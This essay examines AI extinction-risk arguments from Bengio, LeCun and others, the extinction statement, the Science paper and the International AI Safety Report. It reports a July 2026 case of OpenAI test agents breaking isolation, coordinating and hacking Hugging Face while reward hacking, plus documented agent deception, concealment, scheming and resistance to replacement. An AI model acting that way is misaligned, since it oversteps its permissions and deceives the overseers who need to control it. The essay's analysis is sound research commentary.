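An unclear instruction can't fully explain the plague in Bengio's climate example, because he assumes an AI with more emotional intelligence than any human, and it would surely know that nobody wanted one. His FAQ gives a better explanation, that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it. The example then depends on training that has left the system indifferent to what people meant. The AI would also need someone to make the virus. Bengio answers that it could persuade or pay people, and that organised criminals might do the work without knowing who was paying.

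Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which an animal pressed a lever to stimulate its own brain through a wire, and kept pressing until it starved. An AI trained on rewards might find a way to control the reward. It could then put continued reward above any task or safety rule, and people who might cut off the reward would be obstacles.

Competition works more slowly. Companies and armies try many variations, keep the ones that perform best and copy each other's successes. If more autonomous systems perform better, autonomy spreads even if nobody intends it. Bengio wanted a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he thought the safest AI would have no goals. By June 2026 many leading companies were concentrating on autonomous agents, according to Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’*. Bengio's prediction has held up, but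 it was fairly easy to make because Auto-GPT had already shown how to turn a chatbot into an agent.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, running them with reduced safeguards on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online, left each other messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions". The agents obtained a limited amount of private data but did not affect OpenAI's customers.

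On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. An old example is a program trained on a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The July agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. Some agents dropped their own problems and began gathering access and information that might help the whole group. These are instrumental goals in Bengio's sense, and nobody had assigned them. At least one agent noted that the attack was "arguably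 unauthorized" and carried on. This supports Bengio's point that a system can understand what people want and not do it.

The test conditions limit how much one can conclude. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, so attacking Hugging Face was a much smaller departure from their instructions than it would have been for an agent told to book flights. In *Did OpenAI's New Model “Go Rogue”?*, Newport (2026) questioned the phrase "go rogue", which many news reports used. By Bengio's definition the agents were not rogue, because they couldn't have harmed a large fraction of humanity. They also got in each other's way. The FAQ lists reasons switching off a dangerous AI might fail, such as copies on other machines and people who have come to depend on it, but OpenAI did stop these agents once it understood what they were doing.

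One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents inside AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes concealing what they had done. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and information for that study, which METR published in May 2026.

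In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* offered two hypotheses about the causes of this behavior. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in that text. Trial-and-error training then reinforces whatever earned rewards, including flattering or deceiving human raters. He thinks both causes may contribute when a model acts to avoid replacement by a newer version, as some did in staged tests by 2025. This fills the gap that the LessWrong reader noticed in 2023, because it explains how unwanted goals could come from training as well as from badly worded orders. The two causes are still hard to tell apart, and a model that copies a story about a machine trying to survive might need a different remedy from one that has learned that survival brings rewards.

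### Could other AIs defend people?

In the 2019 exchange in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said people could build a second machine solely to neutralise a dangerous one. He expected the second machine to win "every time" if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with jurisdiction only over AIs. This objection directly addresses the step missing from claim 2.

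Bengio agreed in the FAQ that many different safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. But people would first have to know how to make those AIs safe. He was most worried about a sudden jump, in which one algorithmic improvement puts a single system far ahead of the others.

The July 2024 essay adds that having more good AIs than bad ones may not be enough, because the attacker chooses the weapon. A rogue AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and defenders would still have to find a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided biological weapons for fear of infecting their own side, but an AI wouldn't have that reason to hold back. If defenders had a 99% chance of stopping each attack, and the attacks were independent, their chance of stopping a hundred in a row would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. This matters only for weapons where one success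 is fatal, because after most attacks defenders recover and learn something.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reports that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence in July. AI defenders were therefore useful, as LeCun expected, but they did not prevent the break-in. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much those messages mattered. LeCun could fairly reply that nobody had yet built the specialised police force he had in mind.

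### Do goals lead to power-seeking?

LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, citing orangutans, which are clever but solitary and don't try to rule each other. He thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in drives, and pointed out that the coffee robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Zador compared killing people for coffee to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a valid solution that nobody would be likely to find.

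Bengio replied in the FAQ that existing algorithms discover subgoals, and that someone might deliberately program a system to survive. Turner, who published theorems on power-seeking at NeurIPS, thought the 2019 debaters were confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he asks instead how likely it is that power-seeking is optimal, or that training produces it.

The July incident provides some evidence about training. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as probing the limits of the test system, increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. Zador's point about unnatural solutions seems right for easy tasks such as getting coffee, where the ordinary way is also the best one. But the July agents mostly broke the rules when working on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. That fits Bengio's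 account of G and S, in which the trouble starts when the goal is hard to reach by acceptable means. People are likely to give their most capable systems such problems. Still, the agents gathered access to pass a test, which is very different from wanting control of the world.

### LeCun's technical case

LeCun's other objection is that current methods will not lead to superintelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports a talk from April in which he called language models "completely helpless" in the physical world and a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He said they lack a world model, which takes the current state of the world s and an imagined action a and predicts the next state:

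s′ = f(s, a)

A system with a world model can compare the likely results of several actions before it takes one. LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can do this. He expected that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. In June he told an interviewer that language models are useful for coding and mathematics but that reliable general agents will require world models.

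Bengio's argument never relied on larger language models alone. In the FAQ he agreed that fundamental pieces were missing, including a world model, but he thought researchers might find them within a few years. A year later he suggested that the breakthrough could come from combining GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. He and LeCun therefore disagree mainly about timing. Claim 3 applies only once people know how to build superintelligence, so LeCun could be right about language models without refuting it. LeCun is also trying to build what he thinks is missing. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to develop world models, and a machine that foresees the results of its actions and plans towards a goal is very close to what claim 1 describes. LeCun thinks foresight would make such a machine safer, which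 would be true if its safeguards were sound, but Russell had doubted in 2019 that they would be.

The July agents were built on language models, and they combined several previously unknown security flaws over several days. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that such agents can't foresee the results of their actions, at least for actions inside a computer. His case is stronger on reliability. Many agents already had the correct answers but kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so the extra attacks didn't raise their scores. But unreliable agents can still do damage, and LeCun himself said that acting without foresight "might be dangerous". Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of language models, also takes no comfort in their flaws and, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, predicts more incidents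 of this type.

### From "could" to "how likely"

In June 2023 Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in public. A commenter in the forum thread *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recalls Mitchell dismissing the risk as "ungrounded speculation" because earlier fears about technology had been overblown. The FAQ contains a more careful version of this objection, which is that people should give less weight to risks that are distant and hard to model, and so should more or less ignore the risk of extinction.

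Bengio answers that a scenario can be uncertain without being unlikely. If it is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study the details. He adds that the size of the loss also matters. In decision theory, the expected loss is the probability p multiplied by the loss L. Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which L is infinite, so even a tiny p makes the expected loss infinite. In his 2024 essay, Bengio replies that p isn't tiny, because the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance. With a finite L of eight billion lives, the expected loss is 400 million lives.

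This is a good answer to the comparison with Pascal, but the 5% summarizes the intuitions of a field that ChatGPT had just taken by surprise. Bengio trusts the figure about as much as economists' long-term predictions and says it isn't enough to drive policy on its own. The 5% also doesn't follow from claim 3, which would be equally true if the probability were one in a million.

The formula in Bengio's FAQ does more to connect the possibility of rogue AI with a level of risk, because it assigns separate probabilities to malicious use (P_B), dangerous misalignment (P_C) and successful defence (P_D). The July incident is a reason to raise P_C somewhat. It has little bearing on P_B and is mixed evidence on P_D, because the defences failed for days before working. With the other three probabilities at 50%, raising P_D from 90% to 99% cuts the risk from about 4% to about 0.4%. Two people who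 accept every step of the May 2023 argument could therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk because one has more confidence in the defences.

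## What did the extinction statement and the Science paper say, and how were they received?

*Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, on 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's departure from Google became public, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Hinton is the first signatory and Bengio the second. Critics called the statement vague, thought it served the companies whose heads had signed it, and feared it would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. A year later, Hinton and Bengio co-wrote a four-page article in Science with 23 others. It described the danger in more detail and made specific demands of governments, companies and funders, which largely answers the complaint about vagueness. Political scientists have since run experiments to test the complaint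 about distraction, and the results are only partly reassuring.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, kept the text short so that people who worried about AI could all sign it, even if they disagreed about which dangers mattered most and what to do about them. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Few people at the leading labs had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter that March, and Hinton hadn't either. He was one of the first experts to see the new statement, which then circulated inside several large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

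### Who signed

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication. More than 100 of the signatories were AI professors, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did those of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

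The website sorts the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which doesn't separate academics from company staff. Among the first fifty names, 12 of the people labelled AI scientists worked for companies, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The other notable figures include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, a Harvard law professor and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Undark reported that hundreds of signatories had identified themselves as AI scientists, but that figure is not a count of academics.

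Refusals are harder to establish, because a missing name may only mean that someone never saw the text. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of publication, and according to the press release, neither had Meta's leaders. Given his views, he probably didn't want to sign, but neither source records a refusal. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan publicly rejected the statement the day it came out.

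### Common knowledge, and what a signature meant

The centre wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters when people hide an opinion because they think they are alone. In a department of a hundred researchers, forty might worry about extinction, but each might speak up only if sure that twenty colleagues agreed. If they knew only their own views and those of a few friends, all forty would keep quiet, and their silence would make everyone more certain that few others are worried. A public list of all forty names would show each of them that enough colleagues agreed, so they would speak up even though nobody had changed their mind about AI.

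Krueger's memories of ridicule and fear suggest that something like this happened in machine learning. Hendrycks thought so too. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

A worried doctoral student could see from the list of signatories that a hundred professors shared the concern. Nobody collected the names of those who read the statement and disagreed, so the list couldn't show what fraction of the field was concerned.

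Signing the statement also committed people to very little, since it gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Someone could sign while putting the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, and could favour a ban on larger models or carry on building them, as the company heads did. The centre went further in the headline of its press release, which made a claim about the size of the risk by putting it "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war.

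Not everyone who signed the extinction statement became a campaigner on extinction. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed it as an assistant professor at Edinburgh and later reviewed safety papers with Balint Gyevnar. Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence* uses that review to argue against equating AI safety with preventing extinction. She wanted unlikely catastrophes to remain a concern, but a lower priority than the safety problems that engineers can already measure.

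### From the preprint to Science

The longer argument, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), came out as a preprint on 24 October 2023, according to a notice of the same title from CHAI (2023), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The first intergovernmental AI safety summit took place a week later at Bletchley Park in England. The preprint has 24 authors, including Russell, Krueger, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. None gave a leading AI company as their affiliation. Seven are also among the first fifty names on the extinction statement.

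Science published the revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. The computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell had joined as an author. The word "extreme" was new in the title, and the extinction statement now came first in the reference list, where the preprint had listed a technical paper on abilities that appear as language models grow.

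The evidence had also changed. In October the authors described AI systems that feign obedience as a failure so far seen "only in theoretical models". In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had deliberately trained language models to be deceptive and that the deception survived later safety training. The Science version cites that experiment, which shows that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not that models become deceptive without anyone intending it.

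The article appeared as a Policy Forum, a format in which Science prints arguments about policy, according to the publisher's media release in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. Oxford's repository and the Hebrew University's research database, which counts 232 citations, both mark it as peer reviewed, but neither explains what the review involved. Oxford's record gives an acceptance date of September 2023, which can't apply to the final text, which cites work from April 2024. The article presents an argument and no new experiment, so the reviewers had no results to check. Its publication shows that a leading journal was willing to print a policy argument about extinction, but not that reviewers had tested the danger and found it real.

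The preprint's abstract calls it a "short consensus paper", and Oxford's press office used similar words, but the publisher's release mentions "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks. The 25 authors agreed among themselves, which had some value because they came from several countries and disciplines, but nobody had polled the field on their proposals.

### The case for alarm

The Science paper begins with how quickly AI had advanced. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software. Its authors thought technology companies had enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. A note in the references says that Alphabet held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022, and that Altman had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Alphabet's holdings were about 1,100 times that $100 million,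 though it would have had to spend everything on one model to reach that scale. The authors concluded that people must take seriously the possibility of AI outperforming humans in many critical fields "within the current decade or the next".

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors name three kinds of danger, which the Science version calls extreme risks: large-scale social harms, malicious use and irreversible loss of control. Their argument about control resembles the one in Bengio's May 2023 essay but gives more detail about the methods an AI might use. A capable system with a bad goal might gather money and allies, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or hide security flaws in the code it writes for people.

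The preprint cites the power-seeking theorems by Turner and colleagues, among other work, for the claim that systems might use such strategies as a means to an end. Five months earlier, Turner had called his forum version of that result practically irrelevant to alignment. The Science version still cites the theorems.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also describes a way to lose control that doesn't depend on AI seeking power. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company or army that keeps people checking every decision will fall behind rivals that don't, so each has a reason to cut back on checks. People then put AI systems in important roles, and the systems won't need to plot for influence "if it is freely handed over". Bengio had written about competition in May, but mainly as a force that makes systems more autonomous. Here competition is enough to cause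 the loss of control. This route may be more persuasive to readers who doubt that machines will want power, although it takes more steps to lead to anyone's death. Extinction appears only once in the body of the preprint, as the last and worst item in a list of possible outcomes.

### What the authors wanted researchers and funders to do

Some of these problems, the authors argue, won't disappear as AI becomes more capable, and a few may get worse. The preprint has six research priorities:

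- Oversight and honesty, because more capable systems can exploit weak testing better, for instance with answers that are false but convincing.
- Robustness, because systems behave unpredictably in new situations, like the game-playing agent that ran past the coin.
- Interpretability, which means understanding a model's inner workings instead of testing it by trial and error.
- Inclusive development, which covers reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many groups that AI affects.
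- Risk evaluations that detect dangerous abilities earlier, since developers sometimes discover them only after release.
- Emerging challenges such as feigned obedience or resistance to shutdown.

Most of this agenda was already respectable machine learning research. Robustness and interpretability had their own research communities, and AI ethics had long included work on bias. A researcher could work on four or five of the six areas without believing that extinction was likely. This made the agenda easier to accept, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the warnings changed anyone's work.

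The Science version adds an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. It cites an online research tracker and a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Ashwin Acharya, one of the paper's 25 authors, had co-written the report. The estimate covers safety broadly, so the share of papers on loss of control must be smaller, and any such figure depends heavily on how one classifies papers.

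Both versions call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The authors describe this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If safety gets a third and capabilities get the remaining two thirds, the ratio is

(1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

so "comparable" here means half as much. It would still be an enormous change. Going from 2% to a third is an increase of about seventeen times, although papers and money are different measures and safety's share of budgets may not have been 2%. The preprint contains no calculation that leads to a third. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and one of the authors, called it "the minimum" in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. The figure works better as a signal of priorities than as a budget, particularly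 since "ethical use" is broad enough for funders to include many things they already support.

### What they wanted governments to do

The preprint asks governments to make developers register the most powerful systems, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It says regulators should be able to test a system before its release for abilities such as hacking, copying itself or helping to make a pandemic pathogen. It also says developers should be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, it asks governments to be ready to license development, halt it, and limit the jobs the systems may do. The proposals are meant to spare small, predictable models and academic research from heavy paperwork.

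Until such laws existed, the authors wanted companies to publish "if-then commitments", which name a dangerous ability and the specific steps the company will take if a model turns out to have it. In the Science version, they apply the same idea to law. Strict requirements would start automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. This is a sensible answer to uncertainty about timing, because people who expect superhuman AI in five years and people who expect it in fifty can agree on the same rule. But it depends on tests that reliably detect the milestones, and the authors listed better tests among the things the field lacked.

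They also wanted developers to produce safety cases, a requirement they took from industries such as aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator. To show how unprepared governments were to judge such arguments, the paper compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

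### Too vague, or too convenient?

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan objected first to the phrase "risk of extinction from AI". They thought it implied an autonomous rogue machine, and argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner. This was a fair reading of an ambiguous sentence, though Bengio had listed malicious people first among the ways a rogue AI could arise. The *Science* article covers misuse explicitly.

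They then argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads should shut their data centres at once. If the signatories believed the danger was further off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, more urgent problems should come first. Bengio's position falls between the two. He thought no existing system was that dangerous but that one might be within 5 to 20 years, and governments can easily take that long to build a regulator. The argument is stronger against the company heads, who were racing to build the technology they warned about.

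Despite the difference in tone, the preprint's practical recommendations are much the same as the critics'. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce present harms and also prepare for new risks. But they wanted extreme risks to be one part of the discussion without dominating it. They also wanted to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere favours building such systems, a question that neither the statement nor the preprint raises.

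The complaint about self-interest came in two forms. Lazar and colleagues argued that the regulations company leaders proposed would "further cement their power", because large firms can afford a licence more easily than small ones. Nature's editorial of June 2023 argued nearly the reverse, that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar charge in Scientific American, accusing company labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Both complaints could be true if companies welcomed licences for hypothetical future systems and resisted rules on the products they were selling. But critics who make both need to say which kind of regulation they mean, because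 otherwise they can treat either more regulation or less as proof of bad faith.

The charge is also hard to extend from the company heads to the academics. Hinton had given up his job at Google. The Science authors asked for legal liability and for the power to stop development, and Russell said when the paper came out that it called for strict regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". Some of the authors did have ties to business, which the Science version discloses. Hadfield, for example, advised OpenAI until 2023, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The academics also had an interest that the critics seldom mentioned. Several of them worked on AI safety, and moving a third of research budgets there would have brought a lot of money to their own field. These interests don't determine whether the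 argument is right, but they are a reason to check it carefully.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", Nature's editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. They described the concern about extinction as "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), calling it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Both had a stake in the matter, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director.

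Price's 2024 version of the reply, in Royal Society Open Science, is stronger. He grants that time and money are limited, so concern for one risk can cost another something. His main argument is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p of the disaster satisfies

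p > C / L

so doubling L halves the bar. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at NASA aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Seven people died. With eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests, a better comparison is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He admits that this is crude, and it is, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. But his conclusion needs no exact number. To dismiss the risk, Nature's editors would have had to be extremely confident that Russell and others were wrong, and they had no comparable body of expertise to justify that confidence.

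The rule is useful for showing why a journal shouldn't tell people to stop talking about extinction. It is less useful for dividing a budget, because it also lowers the threshold for pandemics and nuclear war, and because C and L don't measure whether a particular research project would reduce the risk.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, raised a different concern in Science in July 2023. In *AI safety on whose terms?* they observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models, where Krueger was a research director that year. Lazar and Nelson did not dismiss future dangers, but they argued that only a "sociotechnical approach" could deal with them, meaning one that studies an AI system together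 with the people and institutions around it. For example, a purely technical agenda would miss the danger of a government using an aligned model to spy on its citizens.

In November, Lazar helped run a two-day meeting at Stanford for safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability in AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the venture capital executive Mike Solana objected to putting the two subjects under one name, calling it absurd to confuse threats to civilisation with complaints about whom an image generator depicts. The Science authors, by contrast, wrote that present and future harms were "not a question of either/or", since the two often share causes and remedies, and they included bias in their research agenda.

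In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 in the United States, 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and 4,800 in the United States. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

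Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much higher or lower people who had read about existential risks rated each item than the control group did. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests, which matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

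| Item | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a serious impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in the first study more worried about immediate harm as well. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). In the larger third study, the estimate was +0.11 (unadjusted P = 0.45), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

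Hoes described the result cautiously, saying in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. One LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went too far in taking it to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, and a person can rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. The critics were mostly worried about legislators, editors and funders, who have limited time and money to divide between the two, however concerned they are about both.

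Governments focused on AI safety at their international meetings in 2023 and 2024 but moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Brookings welcomed this for the time being, because resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent, but still wanted policymakers to understand the existential threat. Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at advocacy and policy organisations, tested messages on the public and found that people responded more to warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection between the end of humanity and their own lives.

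## What does the International AI Safety Report say about loss of control, and whose view is it?

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that he and dozens of other experts prepare for governments. Its three editions, published from May 2024 to February 2026, describe loss of control as a possible but disputed danger and do not estimate its probability. The thirty governments involved nominate people to comment on the drafts, but they do not approve the text or adopt it as their position. Bengio makes the final decisions on the text, so the report is his team's summary of a divided field.

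### How Bengio's team produces it

The report originated at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the report, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing the report. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and decides the scope and final wording. The United Nations and each country at the summit can nominate one member each to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The European Union and the OECD also have members. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their objections printed in the report. Many panel members are officials. The July 2025 list in the UK government's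 *International AI Safety Report* includes Canada's chief science adviser and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. In May 2024, the month the interim report came out, Bengio and his co-authors called in Science for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, the kind of recommendation he could not make as chair of the report.

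In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Bengio explained that he had excluded companies from the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies still supplied much of the research, so he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Reviewers of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI joined them in reviewing the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

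The contributors disagree about extinction. Hinton has been a senior adviser since the first full report. Arvind Narayanan, who publicly rejected the extinction statement, and Alondra Nelson, who questioned the priorities of AI safety in the journal Science, have advised on all three editions. Contributors share credit for the report without necessarily endorsing every sentence, and a disclaimer in the first two editions states that the text does not represent the views of the chair.

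The table compares the report's editions. Its last three columns cover only the section on loss of control. In the report's reference lists, an asterisk marks anything an AI company published, as well as preprints where at least half the authors work for one.

| Edition | Experts | Countries on the panel | Uses of "extinction" | Works cited | Works with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | 1 | 44 | 6 |
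| First full, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | 5 | 68 | 20 |
| Second, February 2026 | over 100 | 29 | 2 | 81 | 14 |

The first full edition of the report has 298 pages, according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The second has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Two short updates came out between them, in October and November 2025.

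### What counts as losing control

The interim report defines loss of control as a situation in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. The first full report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the second report's definition, a situation counts as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

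All three definitions describe a disaster that people may never reverse. Regulators have set a lower bar in the European Union's code of practice, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets this definition beside the first full report's. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, uses wording similar to the EU's in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's agents arguably met this looser standard for several days in July 2026, when they were attacking Hugging Face, but they did not meet the second report's standard because OpenAI stopped them.

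The difference matters legally because California now requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), however, found no common definition clear enough to act on. A company that waited until control was impossible to regain would report far too late, so the International AI Safety Report's definition is better suited to describing the worst case than to triggering an early warning.

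*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects more broadly to the usual definitions, which focus on whether people can constrain an AI. It argues that people ultimately need to control the things they depend on, such as the food supply, and that they could lose this control through disruption alone, without any AI taking charge.

The report has also paid less attention over time to one route to loss of control that Bengio and Hinton described in their 2023 preprint, in which people voluntarily hand over decisions to keep up with competitors. The first full edition calls this "passive" loss of control, as opposed to "active" cases where a system resists its overseers, and concentrates on the active kind because most researchers do. By 2026, the section mentioned the passive kind only in a footnote, with a pointer to a separate discussion of human autonomy.

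### From theorems to experiments

The evidence in the interim report was largely theoretical. The report cited power-seeking theorems like Turner's, but warned that most of these assume a randomly chosen goal. It also cited chatbots that change their stated opinions to match the user's. It concluded that early experiments "weakly" supported the theory.

The first full report added a list of ten abilities that might help a system escape control, including deception, persuasion and copying itself. An outside group had tested OpenAI's o1 model and found that it had the basic abilities for simple "scheming", or pursuing goals by evading oversight. In another study, people under time pressure rated an AI's summaries, and the system learned to write increasingly false but convincing ones, some with invented quotations. The report kept the mathematical models and Russell's example of a robot that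 can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

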